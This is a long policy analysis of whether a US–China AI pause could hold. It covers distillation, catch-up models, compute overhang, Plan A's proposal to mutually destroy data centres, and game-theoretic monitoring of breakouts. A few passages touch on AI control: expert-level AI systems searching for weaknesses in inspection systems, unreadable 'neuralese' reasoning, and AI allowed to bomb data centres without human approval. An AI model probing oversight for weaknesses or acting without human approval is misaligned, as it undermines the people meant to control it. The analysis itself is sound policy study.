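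The best-known estimate of distillation's effect comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. As ChinaTalk describes it, the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. Since 16 times the compute is four doublings, each doubling adds a little over three months, and recovering half the lead is equivalent to having four times as much compute.

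This estimate depends heavily on the ratio of compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one overall, but only about 3.5 to one for a leading American company over a Chinese counterpart. At about three months per doubling, a 3.5-fold advantage is worth about six months, which would account for roughly the whole observed lead without any contribution from distillation. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a fivefold advantage may give a lead of only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

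Some close observers of the field doubt that distillation matters so much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that it gives a model a useful start in learning to reason, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the first reported campaigns "very mixed". ByteDance's experience is some evidence that distillation does matter. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July to stop distilling other companies' models, and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result.

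American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and look for signs of copying. Anthropic says this has reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk doubts the effect will last. Resellers offer access through foreign proxies, and a model that writes code has to show its edits and commands to the user, who can train on them. If the Chinese companies fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was lost data or lost chips, because Washington restricted chip rentals at about the same time.

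Even effective copying may not allow a follower to take the lead. Hindustan Times compares the follower to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: developing better algorithms and data of its own, copying other people's innovations, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Only the first can take it past the frontier, although the other two may bring it close enough to try. Zhang Yiming told his staff much the same, and DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it relied on copying, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

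### From lead to catch-up time

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this water-skier. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and the paper's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, then checked the output. The two main inputs, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months, are judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than measurements.

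Suppose the leader stops when it is ahead by a capability gap G₀. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, d. It includes distillation, but also publications, hiring and theft. If G is the gap that remains, then

monthly fall in the gap = a + d × G

As G shrinks, so does the help from diffusion. The gap after t months is

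G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

This reaches zero when e^(dt) equals 1 + dG₀/a. Let u stand for dG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. The catch-up time is then

T = ln(1 + u) / d

To find u, Gan compares T with the lead. Before the halt the follower was keeping pace with the leader at a speed of a + dG₀, so the lead was G₀/(a + dG₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives

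T / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. So before the halt diffusion supplied about 80 percent of the follower's progress, and d is about 13 percent a month. The follower closes most of the gap quickly and then slows down:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Follower's speed compared with before |
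|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

If the follower had learned nothing from the leader, it would have kept its full speed and caught up in six months.

The weak point is Gan's assumption of a twelve-month catch-up time. If the lead is really four months, diffusion must supply 94 percent of the follower's progress to produce that catch-up time; if the lead is eight months, the figure is 58 percent. A fuller version of Gan's model, in which compute grows and AI speeds up research, shows what happens to a follower that does more of its own research but is still six months behind. In this version, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the second column below squares the research speeds in the first.

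| Follower's research speed at equal capability (leader = 1) | Share of the leader's compute this implies | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

Gan's main case is the first row, where the follower does research as though it had less than 2 percent of the leader's compute. All the estimates above give China more than that. The Institute for Progress ratio of one sixteenth is about 6 percent, which is close to the second row and its catch-up time of nine months. Parrack's ratio for individual companies is about 29 percent, which gives roughly seven months. So if both countries put similar shares of their compute into research, twelve months looks optimistic for the United States, and seven to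 nine months looks more likely.

The Institute for Progress figures give a similar range by a different method. If Chinese compute kept growing as before, China would need 13 months to reach the frozen frontier if distillation no longer helped at all, and about 6.5 months if it helped as much as ever. Successful limits on chips would lengthen that time, while a Chinese decision to pool several companies' chips would shorten it.

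### When a leader slows down but does not stop

Now let the leader continue at a steady speed v. The gap then moves towards a resting level:

resting gap = (v − a) / d

If v is at least equal to the follower's own research speed, a, the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

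In the example with a six-month lead, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's former speed, so the leader could slow down by nearly four-fifths and never lose first place, though it would lose most of its safety margin. If the leader slows to half its former speed, its lead shrinks towards 37 percent of its original size, and the time it could stop without being overtaken falls from twelve months towards seven. If it slows to a tenth of its former speed, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

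In the fuller version of the model, the leader must keep at least 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research to stay ahead indefinitely, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The best common rule in Gan's model of three American companies was only 0.06 percent, which would let a foreign follower take the lead after about 13.6 months. The minimum rises with the follower's compute. If Chinese research used the equivalent of a sixteenth of the leader's compute, the leader would need about 3 percent. With Parrack's ratio for individual companies, it would need about 14 percent.

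Some rules keep the leader only slightly ahead. In Gan's simulations, the follower comes within 1.5 months of catching up under a monthly ceiling on risk, and within 3.9 months if companies may use only older models for AI research. Both rules slow the leader mostly towards the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

Parrack is more hopeful about slowing down. He considers the multiyear lead in compute a more important American advantage than the few months' lead in models. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match China's pace with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. This supports a slowdown better than a full halt, because extra chips can't speed up capability research at a company that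 has stopped doing it.

ChinaTalk compares two milder policies. The first limits the inputs to AI research, such as by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate that research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up much, but probably not all, of the American lead, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American research compute would eliminate only one of the four doublings, or about three months.

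The second policy lets companies keep building but makes them wait longer to release each new model. If they wait six extra months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap may stay the same or even widen. In Gan's terms, distillers can close only the gap to models they can access. But the policy does little for anyone who wants a pause, since capability inside the American companies grows as fast as before.

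La Opinión objects that delays add up, because a rival that gains six months also gains users, data and income that help it build its next model. For now, though, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, and ChinaTalk doubts that revenue lost by the American companies would simply go to Chinese ones.

Amodei's proposed controls would lengthen the catch-up time somewhat. Gan finds that halving diffusion raises a twelve-month catch-up time to 14.9 months, and that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. These delays would help in a pause of about a year but would not make a five-year unilateral pause safe. Cutting off distillation could also backfire in the long run. ByteDance is accepting weaker models now to become self-sufficient. If other Chinese companies did the same, they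 might be further behind when an American pause began but catch up faster during it.

### Theft and stored research

In Gan's formula, the last part of the gap closes most slowly, but theft can close it quickly. Parrack warns that a rival who steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, could wipe out much or all of the American lead overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND report, he says the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state.

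How much time theft saves the follower depends heavily on what is stolen. In the six-month example, theft that closes half of the gap on the first day shortens the catch-up time from twelve months to about eight. It saves only four months because diffusion would have closed that half of the gap fastest anyway. Stealing the leader's best weights saves all twelve months. The follower can then pull ahead of the paused leader through its own research, even if that research is slow.

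Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the chips, staff and tools used to build it. Researchers at Chinese companies told Hindustan Times that distillation has a similar limit, because AI that improves itself may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have. But an AI good enough to automate programming could help build some of that infrastructure, and it would be most valuable to a country with too few chips to have trained it.

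Private research also makes the formula less reliable, though more slowly. The formula compares the capabilities of two countries' best AI systems, but American companies also hold unreleased models, unpublished methods and the results of failed experiments, from which others could learn what not to try. If a pause stopped large training runs but allowed smaller research to continue, as Anthropic did during its winter delay, this private research would accumulate while the best models stayed the same. Through diffusion, a Chinese company that hired people who knew the research, or stole it from servers, could then learn how to build a model better than any that existed.

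A pause would also make American models easier to copy. Normally, distillers have to start again every few months, when a new American model appears. During a pause, they could study one model for as long as it remained on sale, then apply their own reinforcement learning to what they had copied. American companies could use the pause to make their models harder to copy, which Parrack counts among the main benefits of slowing down. But a company that waited until the pause to start this work would be exposed for the first few months, when it has the most to lose.

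## Would AI progress jump when a pause ends?

A paused leader's data centres may keep growing while a follower studies its models. If they do, the leader will restart with far more compute than it had when it stopped. This can create an overhang, which is progress that becomes possible during a pause but that nobody makes until the pause ends. With a large overhang, AI might advance as much in a few months as it otherwise would have in years.

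### What keeps growing and what stops

Most proposals for a pause cover training AI models but not chipmaking. Chips have so many other uses that a ban on making better ones would be much harder to pass. So factories keep producing chips during a pause, and a data centre that is half built when the pause begins will probably open anyway. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the world's spending on data centres in 2026 at almost $1 trillion.

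Better methods accumulate too, if the rules allow small experiments. Extra chips also help existing models do better, because cheaper compute makes it affordable for them to produce many ideas, compare them and check their own work. The best available AI may therefore improve slowly during a pause even though nobody trains a new frontier model.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A reader of the AI Impacts analysis guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training and about eight to run. On the first day after a pause, a company with idle training chips could use them to run thousands of copies of its best model and put them all to work on AI research.

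A pause mainly stops companies from gaining experience with large training runs. AI Impacts points out that a company would do better at a training run of 10²⁸ calculations if it had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. The benefits of some improvements in method also appear only at large scale. New models bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, which help to build the next model. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, which makes it less likely that a company could immediately return to where it would have been without the pause.

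AI Impacts describes two extremes. Either progress follows an underlying curve, and a company jumps back to it as soon as it may train again, or progress resumes at its old rate, and a two-year pause delays it by two full years. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but doesn't know where. It would help to know how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size trained in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, a lack of chips held AI back, and a company with enough new chips could jump ahead. If it would have been much worse, AI lacked methods and experience, and a pause delays at least some of those.

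### A two-year pause in numbers

Gan's model also falls between these extremes. At a given level of capability, the speed of progress is proportional to research capacity, which is the square root of the compute used for capability research. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve. After a 24-month pause, there is 16 times as much compute and four times as much research capacity.

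One might expect twelve months' progress to take a quarter of the time, or three months. It takes a little longer, because capacity would also have grown during those twelve months if nobody had paused. Let capacity be 1 when the pause begins. Without the pause it would have risen from 1 to 2 in the first year. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the amount of research done in a period is proportional to the rise in capacity over that period, which here is 1. After the pause capacity starts at 4, so it has to reach 5 for the same amount of research. That takes

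12 × log₂(5/4) ≈ 3.9 months

The help that AI gives to researchers cancels out, because both paths pass through the same levels of capability. More generally,

time needed = D × log₂(1 + (2^(P/D) − 1) / M)

P is the number of months the same progress would have taken without a pause, D is the doubling time of research capacity, and M is the factor by which capacity grew during the pause. Gan uses an equivalent formula to calculate how fast a secret programme could advance, but the same arithmetic applies to an open restart at full speed.

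For the whole takeoff period, P is 18 months, and the restarted race covers it in 6.5 months. The restarted race covers the second half of the capability scale in about six weeks, compared with about three months in an uninterrupted race.

With a 24-month pause, the takeoff period ends 30.5 months after the pause began, compared with 18 months without a pause. The pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by 12.5 months, and faster progress after the restart makes up the other 11.5.

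All of this depends on how much compute the world adds during the pause. In the table below, compute grows more slowly until the restart and then goes back to doubling every six months.

| Growth of compute during a 24-month pause | Compute at the restart | Research capacity at the restart | Time for the first twelve months' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 16 times | 4 times | 3.9 months |
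| Doubles every 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 7.0 months |
| Doubles every 30 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 9.8 months |
| No growth | Unchanged | Unchanged | 12 months |

If compute growth is halved permanently, including after the restart, twelve months' progress takes 6.5 months, though twelve months' progress is also a smaller amount at the slower growth rate. In either case, halving compute growth removes a large part of the jump.

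The company pauses of 2026 were far too short to test any of this. On Gan's assumptions, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have raised research capacity by about 2 percent.

### Belrose's argument and the replies

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make sudden jumps in AI more likely. She thought nearly all the danger of catastrophically misaligned AI came from such jumps. Gradual progress lets researchers watch each new system misbehave, correct it, and use it to help with the next one. After a sudden jump, they may have to get a far more capable system right on the first attempt. She expected progress to be gradual if nobody interfered, because each further gain takes much more compute than the last.

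A pause would disrupt this. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and if the pause were lifted all at once, companies could use the whole increase immediately. Lifting the pause in stages would soften the jump, but Belrose argued that the amount of compute companies were allowed to use would still grow faster than without a pause.

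She also expected safety researchers to be badly prepared for the restart, because they would have spent the pause testing their ideas on old models. As evidence, she cited the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study and, in her view, achieved very little.

Gan's 16-fold increase takes two years rather than Belrose's ten because it counts all the compute in the world, which grows mostly as companies spend more on it. Belrose counts only the falling price of computation. At her rate, cheaper chips would multiply compute by only 1.7 during a two-year pause, as in the third row of the table, and companies would have to spend about nine times as much to reach a 16-fold increase. Most of the overhang in Gan's example therefore comes from growing budgets, which a pause might well affect.

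One commenter replied to Belrose that the price of chips was not limiting training runs. In 2023 nobody had yet done a billion-dollar run, although several companies could have afforded one, and the largest runs had only recently passed $10 million. The commenter guessed that much larger runs brought sharply diminishing returns, or that it was too hard to make so many chips work together. In either case, cheaper chips would not have led to much larger runs. The reply was reasonable then but is weaker now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compute. They are probably much closer to spending all they can afford, so the additional chips from a pause would matter more.

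The commenter also thought that a pause just below human-level AI might not end in a jump, because better methods and longer reasoning could bring AI to human level while the limit on training was still in force. That would remove the overhang but also defeat the purpose of the pause.

Another reply is that a pause would discourage investment in chips. AI Impacts lists the promise of more capable AI among the things that attract investment, and a company has less reason to build a data centre for a model it may not be allowed to train. But companies would still need chips to serve their customers, and if they knew the restart date, they would have a strong reason to stock up shortly before it. A slowdown could even increase investment, because, as Gan points out, a company allowed to use only a fixed share of its compute for research might buy more compute to regain its speed. Neither of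 Gan's papers models how investment would respond.

An indefinite pause would probably lead to fewer new chips than one with a known end date. A government could also restrict chips directly. AI Impacts notes that the worry about overhang does not apply to policies that make compute more expensive, since companies would then have less compute to use when the pause ends.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

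A researcher at AI Impacts looked for overhang in the history of other technologies, meaning cases where a technology stopped improving for a time, then improved unusually fast when work resumed, until it was back on its old trend. The researcher concluded that such cases are uncommon. Land speed records came closest, but they caught up only partly and did not sustain the faster pace. Few people were trying to break those records, so they are a poor model for an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. The American navy may have followed a similar pattern after the naval treaties between the world wars, but the data on warships were too unreliable to show it.

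This is some evidence against a jump, but it has a serious limitation. A good comparison would be a technology that depends on some input as heavily as AI depends on compute, where outside forces stopped people from using the input while its supply kept growing. AI Impacts doubts that history contains such a case. Most technologies that stalled did so because people had lost interest or money, so no unused input was building up.

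In the discussion of the study, one commenter argued that there was better evidence in the history of AI. New hardware has often let researchers quickly beat the previous best results just by trying algorithms that had previously required too much compute. That supports the idea that unused compute can lead to fast progress. But those researchers had kept training models, and a company coming out of a long pause would have lost some of that practice.

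### Is a faster restart more dangerous?

Gan calculates what a pause does if safety research achieves nothing, so that the pause's only lasting effect is a faster restart. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent.

In the model, each month of using an AI of a given capability adds danger, and so does each step up in capability when companies train a stronger one. People keep using the frozen AI during the pause, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. After the restart, companies have more compute and pass more quickly through the levels at which AI is most dangerous to use, which subtracts 0.201. The danger from training stays the same because companies take the same steps up in capability. The cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173.

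If the pause begins later, the frozen AI is already more dangerous. From month 12.8 of the takeoff period onwards, waiting adds more risk than the faster restart removes, so a pause without any useful safety research raises the overall risk.

Gan's result holds only if a step is no more dangerous when companies take it quickly. Gan acknowledges that a faster restart can add risk if doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the monthly danger of training. Belrose's argument assumes that faster steps are more dangerous, because people who have less time to test a model will miss more of its faults. AI Impacts agrees with Belrose and considers time most valuable for safety when developers are close to building the most dangerous models, which is when the restarted race would be fastest. Nobody has measured how the danger of a step depends on speed, but it is hard to believe that people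 could test a powerful model as well in six weeks as in three months.

### Plan A and its growing stock of compute

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for deliberately building more compute during the slowdown while holding back the software. In July 2026, Tom Davidson argued that this could make a failed agreement much more dangerous. His essay, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares the data centres to dry tinder that a city piles up while it holds back a fire.

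The plan restricts software progress from about 2030. Davidson estimates from figures in the plan's supplement that compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

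These figures depend heavily on how much compute is assumed to speed up research. In Gan's model, ten times the compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. The year would then shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040, which is less extreme but still leaves governments very little time to react.

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that progress needs more than compute. Some steps have to happen in sequence, and more chips don't shorten them. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the last, a researcher can do only two in a fortnight, however large the data centre. This makes an explosion within a day doubtful. It is a weaker objection to a takeoff over a few weeks or months, when AI systems could do many short experiments and run the long ones in parallel.

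Plan A also creates an overhang of methods. Companies are allowed to look for better algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden methods almost immediately. As more companies and countries acquired enough compute during the 2030s, more of them would be able to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might go first.

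How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson gives two examples. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the plan could supply the missing compute and cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

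The plan acknowledges this problem but still calls for building the compute, for two reasons. With enough chips, developers can make AI more capable by using larger models that reason in readable text, and they depend less on new methods such as neuralese, in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read. The extra compute also helps the countries in the agreement stay ahead of covert programmes.

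Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, accepts that the data centres would speed up AI research if the agreement failed and nobody destroyed them. They would also make any failure of inspection or regulation more costly. He therefore sets three conditions for building them:

- Rapid growth in compute must bring large benefits, for example because covert programmes are a serious threat.
- Inspectors must be able to verify reliably what the data centres are doing.
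- The two countries must be able to rely on the destruction of the compute if the agreement fails.

By his own account, building the data centres is a good idea only if all three hold.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A scheme called mutually assured compute destruction is meant to meet the third condition. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only as long as they received regular encrypted messages from the other country. If China found that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same to China.

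Davidson doubts that this would work. If an intelligence explosion takes only a week or two, an inspection system that needs several days to notice it may be too slow. The cheating country could copy its model weights and new methods elsewhere before it lost its data centres, and it would start the next race well ahead. It might also have millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses in the inspection system. Davidson suggests that all AI systems should have safeguards against helping with such a search, although the people who strengthen the inspection system will need to look for the same weaknesses.

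The destruction may also take too long. A country that planned to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to defend its data centres. Keeping that country's armed forces out of the host country and the surrounding region would be one precaution. The arrangement becomes more complicated with more than two powers. If Europe reached the frontier and had some of its data centres near the United States and others near China, neither the United States nor China could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to rely on China for its security, and China might join Europe instead.

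Davidson's biggest worry is that the injured country might not choose destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because it expects the other to retaliate. The same reasoning works against Plan A. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, so it might decide to join the race instead.

The destruction would also leave China relatively weaker. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the stored chips that each country keeps out of its rival's reach. Those stored chips would be what remained once the two countries had destroyed each other's data centres. A Chinese government that mainly wanted to win the race would therefore have reason not to retaliate. To retaliate anyway, it would need to be convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was an unacceptable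 danger to China itself, and its successors would need to keep believing that for as long as the agreement lasted.

To prevent a fast restart, the rival would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres. A country that still had its chip factories could soon replace the data centres, and one that still had its robots could build new factories. By 2040, this could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of a country's industry would be far greater. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the agreement, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but the systems could respond to a false alarm by destroying much of the world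 economy before anyone had checked whether the alarm was real.

False alarms are a concern because a breach may be hard to recognise. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, a critic contrasted the scheme with the radar stations that watch for nuclear missiles. Each side knows what a launch looks like and knows that the other can see it too. The critic argued that the sign of a dangerous AI development would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing with one another.

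The same critic expected governments to worry that a rival would trigger the destruction for other reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain if both countries lost their compute. China might fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction over an unrelated quarrel. The plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before a country resorts to this. When a Chinese company in the scenario discovers a worrying new training method, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it.

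One of the plan's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to give the agreement and would gladly adopt a better one. Even without one, the writer argued, knowledge of each other's research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present race. That may be true while the agreement lasts, but it does not answer Davidson's objection, which is about a race that restarts after the agreement fails, with ten thousand times the compute.

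Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when each is a sovereign country with its own interests. He also argues that making infrastructure vulnerable doesn't necessarily make relations stable. In a crisis, a country that expected to lose its data centres might use them for a breakout while it still could.

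Forethought's essay proposes the reverse of Plan A. Governments would stop building chip factories and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, there would then be far less unused compute. But developers would depend sooner on methods such as neuralese, and a covert programme could steal software much more easily than hardware. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work well only at a very large scale or on the official projects' special chips, so that a thief would gain less from them.

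He is not sure which approach is safer, and he remains broadly sympathetic to Plan A. His case for starting with software is that governments could change their minds later. If the new methods turned out too dangerous, governments could still build more data centres, though it would take time. If they built the data centres first and then found that they could not inspect or destroy them reliably, they would have to persuade their own companies and voters to demolish them.

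## How long could a pause between the United States and China hold?

Destroying data centres is a response to an agreement that has already failed. While an agreement holds, each government has to keep deciding whether to observe the pause or secretly resume development. The United States and China are still far from agreeing to a pause. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides want to share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but a pause is not among these aims. For now, how long a pause would last can only be studied in theory, and the most detailed attempt is in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*.

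### Four outcomes and their scores

In Gan's game, a leader and a follower six months behind have stopped capability research but continued safety research. At each review date, each country chooses whether to continue the pause or advance in secret. Its score depends on the risk of catastrophe, what it keeps if no catastrophe occurs, and its costs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both advance.

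| Outcome for a country | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The score for a mutual pause, for example, is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The order of the four scores makes this a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0. A mutual pause would give each country 1.5 more, with 0.9 from the lower risk and 0.6 from money not spent on development. The 1.5 is also the most either country would pay to make the agreement work.

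Monitoring helps because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. In the example, this leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the country gains by carrying it out, even though doing so raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. It recovers half of the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk, and loses 0.6 to extra costs and 0.2 to extra danger to its survival, for a net gain of 0.4.

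That margin is not large. If a race between two countries carried a risk above 53 percent, and everything else stayed the same, the country that had been cheated would do better to keep to the pause than to race. Its rival could work this out too, and would then have no reason to fear being caught.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times per month that it would expose a breakout in progress. If the response window is w months long, a breakout escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−m × w). A country compares the breakout's expected score with the 2.5 it gets from the pause, and keeps to the agreement if

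e^(−m × w) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

So the chance of escaping discovery must be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a twelve-month window, m, the monthly chance of detecting a breakout, has to be about 0.032. Monitoring that weak would take 31 months on average to notice a breakout, but it is enough to deter one, because an about one-in-three chance of being caught within the window and losing the benefits of cooperation outweighs the temptation to break out.

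However, this much monitoring deters only a government that calculates in this way. If a government broke out anyway, perhaps because it overrated its own secrecy, it would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take an m of 0.19, which is more than the countries would accept. In the example, each country gains 1.5 from the pause and loses 27 × m to monitoring, so neither would accept an m above 0.056. Even at that level, just under half of all breakouts would be discovered within twelve months.

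Together the two limits give the shortest window for which the agreement can hold, which is 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. With a longer window, both countries can sustain enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Gan then calls cooperation "supportable", meaning only that neither country would gain by breaking the agreement while the other observed it; both would still race if each expected the other to.

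### The same gap, less time

At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months to catch up with the leader. During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both countries' compute keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later would therefore have more chips to close the same gap, and would need less time to do it.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of the monitoring needed | Score left for each country |
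|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but paying them would leave each country with a payoff below the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would rather give up the agreement.

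Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal any of this, because the gap between them is the same in month 24 as on the first day. A deadline for detecting breaches can go out of date in the same way. If the follower broke out in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met a one-year standard that made sense when the pause began, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

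The pause in Plan A is meant to last five years, more than three times as long as this example allows. The comparison is loose because Gan freezes both countries at the start of the takeoff period, while Plan A holds them near its end, where a breakout could lead straight towards superintelligence. There is no reason to expect the same 18.9-month window there, but the window would still shrink as long as compute kept growing.

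A breakout also has to succeed before the pause ends. If the follower needs twelve months to catch up, it cannot overtake a leader who will restart in ten. With that gap, a pause of less than a year would be protected from the first day, even with poor monitoring. Renewing the pause would remove this protection, because a secret programme begun in the first term would have the whole second term to finish. Before renewing, each country would need to be satisfied that the other had not cheated.

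Other game theorists see a known end date as a weakness. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that repeatedly choose between careful and accelerated development. Each can threaten to race forever if the other cheats once. If both know which round is the last, neither can threaten anything in that round, so both cheat. Because they will cheat in the last round whatever happens, the threat also fails in the round before it, and so on back to the first. With no known end, the threat can work if the countries do better under mutual restraint in the meantime and expect many more rounds before artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for people at most mental work) arrives. If it might arrive next month, the threat is a weak deterrent because there may be few rounds left in which to carry it out.

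The two results differ because a player in the RAND game can benefit from cheating in the same round, while the follower in Gan's version has to catch up before it benefits. Gan's version is more realistic for a short pause, because training a better frontier model takes time.

### What would move the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
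| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The price of monitoring matters most. This fits the view in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries' ability to reach AI agreements may depend on their ability to check compliance. But nobody knows the price, and the 27 in Gan's example is not an estimate of it.

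Every month that a country needs to respond shortens the window by a month. Gan holds this delay constant, but it would probably lengthen as the pause went on and research teams broke up. A government could prevent that by keeping a programme ready to restart at short notice, but the programme might look to its rival a lot like preparation for a breakout.

An agreement can also last longer if it makes the pause safer. In the main example, the follower's safety research yields half as much as the leader's. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader, the simulated risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. To illustrate the effect, Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the score for a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive and monitoring more valuable, so a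 window of 5.4 months is enough for the pause to hold. But inspectors would also have to check the safety research, and if that raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent, the agreement would last no longer than before.

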